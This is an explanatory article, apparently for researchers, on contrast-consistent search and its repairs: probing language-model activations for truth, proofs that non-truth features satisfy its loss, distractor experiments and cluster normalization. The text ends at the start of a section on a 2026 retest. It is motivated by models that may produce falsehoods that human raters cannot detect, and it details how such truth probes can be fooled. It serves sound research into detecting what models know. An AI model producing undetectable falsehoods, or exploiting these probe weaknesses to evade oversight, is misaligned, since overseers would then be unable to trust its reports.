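# Proposed repairs to consistency-based truth probing

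## How contrast-consistent search works and where it fails

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for getting yes-or-no answers from a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. It doesn't rely on the text the model produces or require labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because the training target for language models is never quite truth. A model trained to imitate human writing will pick up human misconceptions, and a model trained to write what human raters like may produce falsehoods that the raters can't detect. CCS rests on the hope that the model still computes internally whether a statement is true, since this is useful for many tasks, and that truth has enough logical structure for researchers to find it in the activations without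 knowing the answers in advance.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that features unrelated to truth can have exactly the structure that CCS looks for, and showed that in practice CCS often finds one of them. Researchers have since proposed repairs, each aimed at a particular weakness of the original method.

### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

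A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer's activation at the last token, though middle layers worked better for two of their models.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. The probe in CCS is linear. It takes the dot product of the activation φ(x) and a weight vector θ, adds a constant b, and applies a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output, p(x), stands for the probability that the statement x is true. The vector θ defines a direction in activation space, which is a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false statements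 towards the other.

Finding such a direction is routine when labels are available, since one can collect statements of known truth value and fit a logistic regression. CCS is for cases where nobody has labels, or where the only labels come from people who may be wrong.

Contrast-consistent search uses contrast pairs instead of labels. A contrast pair is a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", written out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). One text is true and the other is false, and nobody needs to know which is which. Other tasks with two possible answers can also be turned into contrast pairs. For example, a film review can be followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other.

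The two halves of a contrast pair differ in truth value, but they also differ in that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detects only the difference in endings is useless, because it gives the same answer to every question. CCS therefore normalizes the model's activations before training. It computes the mean activation of all the positive halves in the dataset and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the negative halves with their own mean. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, which they found less essential, and Farquhar and colleagues divided by the standard deviation. This step is called whole-dataset normalization here and Burns-Norm in some later papers.

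A small calculation shows why subtracting the mean should remove the signal for the word "Yes" but keep the signal for truth. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". Every positive half has the value +1 there, so the mean is +1, and subtracting it leaves zero everywhere. Suppose another direction has the value +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, half of the positive halves are true and half are false, so their mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

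The normalization weakens the truth signal when the labels are imbalanced. When "Yes" is right 90% of the time, the mean along the truth direction is 0.8, and the variance that truth contributes among the positive halves is only 36% of what it would be in a balanced dataset. When "Yes" is always right, truth and the word "Yes" are indistinguishable in the data, and the normalization removes both. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. The forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* objects that if the method depends on this balance, it isn't truly unsupervised, since balancing the labels requires having them.

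### The two losses

Training adjusts θ and b to bring the probe's outputs on the contrast pairs as close as possible to satisfying two conditions. Each condition has a loss, a number that is zero when the condition holds and grows as the outputs depart from it.

The consistency condition is that a statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to one:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

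On its own this has a silly solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent and carries no information. Hence the confidence condition, under which at least one half of the pair should have a probability near zero:

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

This loss also has a trivial solution on its own (output 0 for everything), but neither trivial solution minimizes the sum of the two losses. CCS minimizes that sum, averaged over all the pairs.

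If the probe gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2 for a pair, the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, so its total is five times as large. A probe that always outputs 0 has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

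To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two estimates it has of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

averaged prediction = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

In the example this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as a "Yes".

The loss in contrast-consistent search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that assigns 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one is just as consistent and confident as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and kept the better accuracy. They also sketched a way to determine the orientation without labels, using conjunctions of statements. Keeping the better score is a mild form of supervision, since it uses one bit of label information per test set. It also raises the chance baseline slightly. Random guessing on 400 test questions would average about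 52% when scored this way, and no probe can score below 50%.

### What the first results were

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to common-sense reasoning, with about nine prompt templates per dataset. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. Because the loss can have more than one local minimum, they trained ten times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

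On the other five models, CCS got 71.2% of the answers right on average. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, after a calibration step that sets the decision threshold so that half of the answers come out each way. Logistic regression trained with labels got 83.7%. Results varied considerably between models. For RoBERTa, CCS did two points worse than asking the model directly, and for GPT-J it got 61.7%, compared with 78.1% for logistic regression.

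Two further results suggested that the method was more than a slightly better way of reading the outputs. In the first, which is weaker evidence, Burns and colleagues put a prefix of absurdly wrong answers in front of the question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For the model UnifiedQA, accuracy from direct questioning dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But UnifiedQA was the only model the prefix affected much, and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model. The second result is stronger. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, with a prompt arranged so that the outputs carried little useful information. CCS classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a method based on the outputs.

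CCS finds a feature that correlates with the correct answers on many datasets, but it is unclear whether the logical constraint in its loss contributes much to this.

### A simpler method that does nearly as well

Burns and colleagues also tested a competing method that doesn't use the CCS loss, called contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC). It takes the normalized activations, subtracts the negative half of each pair from the positive half, and runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences to find the direction along which they vary most. Questions whose difference falls on one side of zero along that direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. The method doesn't use probabilities, gradient descent or any condition about negation. Its average accuracy was 70.1%.

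One line of algebra makes the coincidence less mysterious. Pick any direction, and let A be the score of a positive half along it and B the score of the matching negative half. CRC-TPC picks the unit-length direction with the largest variance of A − B. Writing E for the average over all pairs,

Var(A − B) = E[((A − E[A]) − (B − E[B]))²]

= E[(A − E[A])²] + E[(B − E[B])²] − 2E[(A − E[A])(B − E[B])]

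= Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Normalization has already made the averages E[A] and E[B] zero, so Var(A) and Var(B) measure how far the scores lie from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The covariance is negative when the two halves of a pair get scores of opposite sign. Since the covariance is subtracted, this kind of consistency increases the total. A direction of high variance in the differences therefore tends to roughly satisfy the criteria in the CCS loss, even though they were never explicitly imposed.

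When scores are +1 and −1 equally often, the scores for each half of a pair have a variance of 1. If the two halves always get opposite scores, the covariance is −1 and the variance of the difference between the scores is 1 + 1 − 2(−1) = 4. If they always get the same score, as they would along a direction for the length of the review or the name of the film, the covariance is +1 and the variance of the difference is 0. If the scores are unrelated, it is 2. Subtracting one half from the other cancels whatever they have in common, which is most of what's in the activation of a 200-word film review.

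Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that the consistency loss seems to add little to CCS. By his figures, CRC-TPC is roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from contrast pairs combined with ordinary unsupervised learning. A stricter comparison counts only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, and CRC-TPC still keeps about 95% of that advantage (20.1 of 21.2 points).

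This weakens the logical motivation for CCS. A feature's salience is its variance in the differences, so a direction scores well if its value flips between the halves of a pair and varies a lot, whether or not it tracks truth. Salience isn't strictly a property of the model's behaviour either, since, as Burns and colleagues note, one can stretch a direction in one layer and shrink it again in the next without changing what the model does. They also tried bimodal salience search, a variant that looks for two tight clusters regardless of scale, and it scored 70.2%.

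### Two theorems about what the loss permits

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model would satisfy the consistency properties of truth. Farquhar and colleagues showed that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss as well as truth does.

Their first theorem goes like this. Let h be any function whatever that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Define a probe by

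p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Then the CCS loss is zero, its minimum, and the averaged prediction is h(q). By substitution, the consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. Since h(q) is either 0 or 1, one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is 0, so the confidence loss is also 0.

An example with four film reviews shows how little this constrains h. Both prompts in each review's contrast pair end with the same word, either "Shed" or "Banana", chosen at random for that review. The function h is 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana". The table compares a probe that tracks the review's sentiment with one built from the random word.

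| Review | Sentiment | Added word | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Word probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | Shed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | positive | Banana | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | Shed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | negative | Banana | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The word probe gets two of the four sentiments right, no better than chance, yet its loss is zero. Four questions allow sixteen different sets of answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss, so the word is not special.

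The word probe in the table outputs 1 when "Shed" appears with "positive" or "Banana" appears with "negative". Its output has to flip with the label, because a probe that output 1 whenever "Shed" appeared would give 1 for both halves of the first pair, and the consistency loss would be 1. Truth has the same form, since the statement about a review is true when a good review is paired with "positive" or a bad one with "negative". If the words and the sentiments are balanced, both combinations average to zero within the positive halves, so subtracting the means in whole-dataset normalization leaves both unchanged and can't distinguish them.

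The second theorem covers realistic probes, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. It needs a notion of "exclusive or" for such numbers:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a.

When b is 0 this leaves a as it is, and when b is 1 it turns a into 1 − a. Now take any probe p, let f(q) be the 0-or-1 answer it gives to question q, and let g be any other set of answers one might like. Define a new probe by

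p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], for both halves x⁺ and x⁻.

The new probe keeps the old probe's outputs wherever the old probe gives the desired answer, and replaces both outputs with their complements wherever it doesn't. The new probe gives exactly the answers g, and its loss is the same as the old probe's.

The pair from the earlier example shows why. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 by their complements gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss was (0.9 − 0.8)² and is now (0.1 − 0.2)², so it is still 0.01. The confidence loss as Burns and colleagues wrote it does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it only checks for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a quirk with no good reason behind it. (A probe forced to output one constant number would do best at 0.4, when by symmetry 0.6 ought to be just as good.) They therefore proved the theorem for a symmetric version,

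min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²,

which equals 0.01 both before and after the swap, and they used the same version in all their experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that the unwanted probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear classifier can implement the word probe only if the model's activations contain a direction for the combination of word and label. Linearity is a weaker restraint than one might hope, though, because a linear probe can in general fit any labelling of the training texts when the activations have more dimensions than there are texts. Which probe training produces depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the model. The theorems do rule out arguing from the loss alone that CCS finds truth. If it does find truth, there must be another reason, for instance that truth is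 unusually salient, and that reason would need to be tested.

### What CCS finds when there is something else to find

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research ran five experiments on this. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They also tested T5-11B, which the original work had used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. In four of the experiments, they compared classifiers trained on different wordings of the same prompt. They trained CCS and applied both PCA (CRC-TPC) and k-means clustering to the contrast-pair differences. An untrained random probe served as the lower baseline and logistic regression trained with labels as the upper baseline. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the one with the lowest loss.

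The first experiment added random words to prompts about IMDb film reviews. With the ordinary prompt, all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well. When the prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The researchers then scored the same probes on how well they identified the final word. PCA and k-means did well, while the CCS results split into two groups, with a substantial number of seeds at 100%. The seeds differ only in the initial values of the probe's parameters. The theorems give no reason to expect that choosing the seed with the lowest loss would exclude the probes that detect the random word.

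The result isn't universal. On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts sorted by topic, Chinchilla's activations separated right from wrong answers more strongly than they separated the two words. PCA and k-means found the right answers there, while CCS sometimes found them and sometimes found the difference between the two words. T5-FLAN-XXL was generally more resistant. T5-11B failed differently on DBpedia, where every unsupervised method was near chance although logistic regression could solve the task. The information was linearly represented but not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find. These results fit the view that such methods find whatever is most salient, whether or not it is truth.

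Real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the researchers next wrote an opinion into the prompt. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, shows the review, and then states at random that Alice thinks it is positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. The pattern held for most combinations of model and dataset and across the layers of Chinchilla. For Chinchilla and T5-11B, a single mention of Alice's view was enough. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions (such as "She says it's clearly positive") before it showed the same pattern, and even with five mentions its CCS probes still split into two groups.

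The experiment clearly shows that CCS can miss the truth, but it is much weaker evidence about what CCS finds instead. CCS may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another possibility. Alice's view puts the word "positive" or "negative" into the prompt, and the contrast pair then adds another "positive" or "negative" at the end. A feature for whether the two words match would produce the same results without representing anyone's beliefs.

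In the third experiment, the researchers tried to remove the matching words. The prompt gives three worked examples in which Alice sorts texts by topic. In the modified version, she answers correctly unless the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer about those texts. Alice gives no opinion on the final text, so a probe can agree with her only through what her earlier behaviour implies. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end meant "true", so that the sign ambiguity would not hide the effect.

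With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on the company texts while doing well on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, though a plot of the leading principal components showed four clusters, so a clustering method could have split the data in either of two ways. The other two models didn't reproduce the CCS result. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate under both prompts. T5-11B's CCS probes scored about 60% on the non-company texts and much better on the company texts under both prompts, and the researchers think those probes had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model representing someone else's point of view, but the effect appeared in only about half the seeds of one method on one model.

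The fourth experiment compared three prompts that a practitioner might reasonably choose, with no feature deliberately planted in them. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around common misconceptions. The default prompt asks whether an answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt adds instructions to take each question literally, as a question about the real world, and not to fall for common myths. The "professor" prompt attributes the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods did worse with the default prompt than with either of the others, and the gap was widest for PCA and k-means. On the other two models the differences were less systematic, and T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt.

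Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods were detecting the model's knowledge, an instruction to read the question literally shouldn't matter. That may be a little too strong. Burns and colleagues had said from the outset that CCS works only when the model is actively evaluating whether the input is true, and a warning about myths in the prompt might well cause it to do so. But if CCS depends on the prompt in this way, the user has to pick the right one, and there is no principled way to do that without labels.

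The last experiment measured how often CCS and PCA give the same answer to the same question. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 68% if both are right 80% of the time. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case. The baseline is low, since any two methods that do better on the same questions will beat it. Still, the result is consistent with the near-equal accuracies in the original paper. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means also performed well and varied less between seeds than CCS, so the simpler methods were, if anything, the safer choice.

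### Seven ways to fail

These failures don't all have the same cause, and a change to the method can fix one without fixing the others. They also remain a concern for later methods. A more recent comparison of techniques on the AI company Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still includes tests with salient features other than truth and tests with imbalanced data. Repairs to CCS need to address seven failures in particular.

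- Underdetermination: many features unrelated to truth satisfy the training condition as well as truth does. This is the content of the two theorems.
- Distractor capture: the probe learns a salient feature other than truth, such as "Banana". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to an unstated assumption in CCS, that once normalization has removed the most salient difference between the halves of a pair, the next most salient one will be knowledge.
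- Prompt dependence: accuracy changes with the wording of the prompt template, and nobody can tell without labels which wording is best.
- Simulated belief: the probe finds what a character or group represented by the model would hold true, as opposed to what the model itself has learned. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency methods to run into this one too.
- Unstable training: probes that differ only in their random initialization learn different features. Schouten and Bloem (2025) have rewritten CCS as an eigenproblem with a closed-form solution, which needs no random starting point.
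- Sign ambiguity: the method finds an axis but can't tell which end of it means "true".
- Uneven labels: when most of the unlabelled training statements are true, or most are false, normalization can remove part of the truth signal along with the words "Yes" and "No".

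## Normalizing activations cluster by cluster

Farquhar and colleagues found that when film review prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed", their probes sorted the reviews by that last word and ignored the sentiment. This is surprising because the word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so subtracting one half from the other should cancel it.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya and colleagues, proposes a repair for this kind of distractor capture. The method sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately before training the probe. This preprocessing is meant to remove the distractors and leave truth as the most salient feature. It doesn't change the CCS loss, so the theorems about what that loss permits still apply.

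### How a shared word gets into the difference

A linear probe can detect the word only if the activations contain a direction for the combination of word and answer. This combination is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions is true, for instance when the prompt ends in "Shed" or the answer is "positive", but not both.

Coding features as +1 and −1 keeps the algebra short, because the product of two such numbers carries the same information as their XOR. Let w be +1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Let a be +1 in the half that answers "positive" and −1 in the half that answers "negative". A half is true when s and a agree, so truth is the product sa.

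| Feature | Positive half | Negative half | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, w | w | w | 0 | w |
| Sentiment of the review, s | s | s | 0 | s |
| Answer, a | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Word × answer, wa | w | −w | 2w | 0 |
| Truth, sa | s | −s | 2s | 0 |
| Word × truth, wsa | ws | −ws | 2ws | 0 |

The word on its own cancels in the difference, and subtracting the mean removes the answer, which contributes the same 2 to every pair. The combination of word and answer contributes +2 for "Shed" and −2 for "Banana". These average to zero when the two words are equally common, so the combination remains after the mean is subtracted, as truth does. The probe then tends to learn either truth or the combination, whichever is more salient.

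This explanation works only if models represent such combinations, including ones with no apparent use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to show that they don't, but found that they do. The test used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. Marks then centred the activations for negated and unnegated statements separately, as whole-dataset normalization does with the two halves of contrast pairs. This removed the linear signal for "not", but the signal for the combination remained.

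Shuffling the model's weights made the effect disappear. In the shuffled network, the probe no longer beat 75%, the accuracy it can get by detecting "Alice or not", because ordinary "or" agrees with XOR in three of the four cases. So the combinations seem to come from something the model has learned, and high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't explain them.

Replications in the comments on the post had more mixed results. One reader, working with a different model, got above 90% on each of two features but no more than 75% on their XOR, and reported low confidence in the result. Another found that Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one point in its training. A third suggested that models may not compute XORs as such. If a model represents one feature slightly differently whenever the other is present, for instance because the two compete for the same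 attention heads, a probe can pick up the difference.

If this last account is right, combinations should usually be weak, which is consistent with Marks's plots. "Alice" and "not" appear among the first three principal components, but their XOR appears only from about the sixth. A weak feature can still interfere with contrast-consistent search because the normalization and the subtraction have already removed the strong ones.

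### The algorithm

Cluster normalization tries to remove the combination of word and answer by centring the "Shed" pairs and the "Banana" pairs separately. The combination contributes the same +2 to every "Shed" pair, so subtracting the mean of those pairs removes it. The user doesn't know what the distractor is, so a clustering algorithm has to find the groups.

1. Run the model on both halves of every pair, and record the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last token in a chosen layer.
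2. Average the two halves of each pair: m = ½[φ(x⁺) + φ(x⁻)].
3. Cluster these averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying in the same dense region, with ordinary Euclidean distance and a minimum of five pairs per cluster. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
4. Within each cluster c, subtract the mean of the positive halves from each positive half and divide by their standard deviation: [φ(x⁺) − μ_c⁺] / σ_c⁺. Do the same for the negative halves with their own mean and standard deviation.
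5. Pool the normalized pairs again and train CCS, CRC-TPC or any other unsupervised probe on them.

The second step averages each pair to preserve the difference between true and false statements. If the algorithm clustered the raw activations, it might put the true halves in one cluster and the false halves in another, and the normalization would then erase that difference, which the probe is meant to find. Averaging a pair cancels both the answer and the truth of the statement but keeps the word, as the last column of the table shows, so the clusters can depend on the word but not on truth.

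The sentiment of a review also survives the averaging, because both halves of each contrast pair contain the same review. If the clustering put favourable reviews in one cluster and unfavourable ones in another, "positive" would be the right answer to everything in the first cluster, and normalization would remove the truth signal. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge more generally, in their limitations, that the method relies on the averages containing no information related to knowledge. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need further study. For film reviews the assumption looks doubtful as stated, since a model that can judge a statement about a review's sentiment has presumably represented the sentiment somewhere. But the method only needs the sentiment to be too faint in the averages to shape the clusters.

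At test time, Laurito and colleagues went back to normalizing over the whole dataset. A new contrast pair might come from a different dataset and belong to none of the training clusters, and they wanted a probe that works in the model's ordinary activation space. Using the same test procedure as Burns and colleagues also made the results comparable. The clusters therefore affect only which direction the probe learns. The distractor is still in the test data, so the probe has to be insensitive to it.

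### A small example

A simplified example shows the effect of the clusters, using centring without dividing by the standard deviation. It starts from the differences, because centring each half and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting first and then centring. Truth contributes +1 or −1 to each difference along one direction. The combination of word and answer contributes +3 or −3 along a second, perpendicular direction. The table lists both numbers together, with truth first.

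| Last word | Right answer | Difference | Centred over the dataset | Centred within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | positive | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Shed | negative | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Banana | positive | (1, −3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Banana | negative | (−1, −3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) |

The mean of all four differences is (0, 0), so centring over the dataset changes nothing. The variance is 1 along the truth direction and 9 along the distractor direction, so CRC-TPC learns the distractor word and gets half of the sentiments right. If the clustering separates the two words, the "Shed" cluster has a mean of (0, 3) and the "Banana" cluster has a mean of (0, −3). Subtracting each cluster's mean leaves a variance of 1 along the truth direction and 0 along the distractor direction, so CRC-TPC learns truth.

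On a test set with whole-dataset normalization, the differences look like the fourth column again, with the distractor at full strength. The probe uses only the first number, so it gets all four right. A probe trained on real activations won't be perfectly perpendicular to the distractor, and the margin for error here is fairly small. If the learned direction tilts towards the distractor by more than about 18 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 1/3), the distractor determines every answer.

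Even with perfect clustering, normalization does not remove one kind of combination. The product of word and truth, in the last row of the earlier table, contributes +2 and −2 equally often within the "Shed" pairs and within the "Banana" pairs, so its mean is zero in both clusters and subtracting the mean does not change it. Laurito and colleagues keep such combinations on purpose because they are related to knowledge, and within a single cluster they do track truth. But in the coding used here, a probe along this direction would answer every "Shed" review correctly and every "Banana" review wrongly, or the reverse, which makes it useless on the pooled data. The method depends on this feature being less salient than truth.

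### What the clusters cost

Whole-dataset normalization weakens the truth signal when the labels are uneven. Cluster normalization requires the stronger condition that labels be reasonably even within each cluster.

In a cluster of four pairs where the positive half is true three times and false once, the differences along the truth direction are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5. Centring turns them into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The signs are still right, but the variance about zero has dropped from 1 to 0.75. If the positive half is true in all four pairs, every difference is 1 and centring leaves four zeros, so the cluster no longer provides the probe with any information about truth. In general, when the positive half is true in a fraction p of a cluster's pairs, centring keeps a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the variance about zero.

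Small clusters alone are not a serious problem. If the right answers are distributed at random, normalizing a cluster of five pairs preserves 80% of the truth variance on average, and removes all of it in only one such cluster in sixteen.

A distractor that is correlated with the right answer does more damage. Suppose 90% of the "Shed" reviews are favourable and 90% of the "Banana" reviews are unfavourable. If the dataset is balanced overall, whole-dataset normalization preserves all of the truth variance, while perfect clustering by word leaves only 36% of it. In their tests with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, Laurito and colleagues assigned the distractor at random, so the clusters had no built-in tendency to favour one answer. In real datasets, clusters may have such a tendency. For example, reviews of a particular genre may be mostly favourable, and a clustering algorithm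 might well group reviews by genre.

Several distractors at once also make clustering harder. To make each of k independent two-way distractors constant within every cluster, the algorithm has to find 2ᵏ clusters. With eight distractors and 1,000 pairs, there would be 256 clusters of about four pairs each, fewer than the minimum of five.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues ran most of their tests on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using activations from three quarters of the way through its layers. They trained on 70% of the pairs, tested on the other 30%, and fitted 50 probes in each condition. The first two tests repeated the random-word and Alice experiments on IMDb film reviews. The third compared prompt wordings on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims, many of which concern common misconceptions. The table gives mean accuracies, with logistic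 regression as the supervised upper bound.

| Test | Probe | Whole-dataset normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Default wording | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Default wording | CRC-TPC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
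| Literal wording | CCS | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Literal wording | CRC-TPC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Professor wording | CCS | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Professor wording | CRC-TPC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalization succeeds most clearly in the experiment with random words. Without it, both unsupervised probes do little better than guessing. With it, CCS gets about 60% of the supervised probe's advantage over guessing, and CRC-TPC gets about 70%. As expected from the small example, the first principal component separates the two words before normalization and separates favourable from unfavourable reviews afterwards.

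The gap to 0.94 is still large. Clusters that partly follow the sentiment might account for some of it, as might the surviving product of word and truth, but both are guesses. When asked directly about reviews without any added word, Mistral-7B got 86% right, more than either repaired probe. The comparison is not exact, because the random word comes after the answer, so the researchers couldn't ask the direct question with the word in place.

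The Alice test is harder to interpret. CCS improves by 21 points and CRC-TPC by one. Laurito and colleagues attribute the CCS gain to the removal of Alice's opinion as a distractor, but they also report that, with whole-dataset normalization, her opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on this model. Most of the probes were near chance on the sentiment without having learned what Alice thinks, so clustering may have helped them in some other way. The gain still has practical value, since CCS with clusters reached 77%, compared with 59% from asking the model directly with Alice's opinion in the prompt.

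Cluster normalization changes accuracy by at most one point in either direction in the prompt-wording test. Laurito and colleagues expected this and ran the test to show the limits of their method. They reason that the prompts contain no distractor to remove, and that the wording changes the knowledge feature itself. Their results suggest a slightly different explanation, which is that the wording changes how salient truth is. Subtracting cluster means would not make a weak feature stronger. Logistic regression gets 81% with every wording, so the right answers are just as available to a linear probe under the default prompt, but the unsupervised methods fail to find the best direction. In the plots of principal components, true and false answers also line up a little better with the first component under the literal and professor wordings.

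The researchers also tried TruthfulQA, the dataset from the original wording experiment, which they had moved away from because they found many of its questions ambiguous. The accuracies varied too much between probes to support a conclusion.

### Other models and a failed replication

Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word and Alice tests on Gemma-7B, Phi-2, Phi-3, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each model. In the random-word test, cluster normalization usually beat whole-dataset normalization. It also tended to do better in the Alice test, but by a smaller margin, partly because ordinary CCS performed better on that test than in the original experiments. The average gain for CCS in the Alice test was consistent at every depth except the middle of the network.

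In the Alice test, by contrast, cluster normalization lowered Phi-2's accuracy. The researchers suggest that Phi-2 may be a less capable model, but their direct-questioning results give this little support. On the test's unmodified prompts, Phi-2 answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for Gemma-7B and 50% for Pythia-6.9B, neither of which stood out in the same way. Direct questioning is a rough measure of ability in models like these, so the suggestion could still be right, but the drop in accuracy needs a better explanation. Without labels, a user couldn't tell that normalization had lowered accuracy.

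The researchers tried three models and couldn't reproduce the result of the third original distractor experiment on any of them. In that experiment, nearly half of Chinchilla's CCS probes on DBpedia had tracked the opinion implied by Alice's worked examples. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition with either kind of normalization, and none came close to consistently giving Alice's wrong answers about companies. CRC-TPC scored 100% on company texts even with Alice's examples in the prompt.

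They think the most likely reason is size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, and a smaller model may not represent an implied opinion as cleanly. That may be so, but when the researchers asked the smaller models for the answer directly, Alice's examples cut accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. Her pattern changed what the models wrote, yet it wasn't salient where the probes were applied. This is encouraging for unsupervised probing in general, since the probes stayed accurate when the models' own answers did not. It provides no evidence about cluster normalization, because there was no failure to repair. The clear improvements come from the tests with random words, which are the least realistic of the distractors.

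### The 2026 retest

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) independently tested cluster normalization and got a less favourable result. They used GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Each prompt contains a problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. The two halves of the contrast pair label this claim "True" and "False". As a distractor, the researchers inserted a line in which an unsure user reports a professor's answer, which matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

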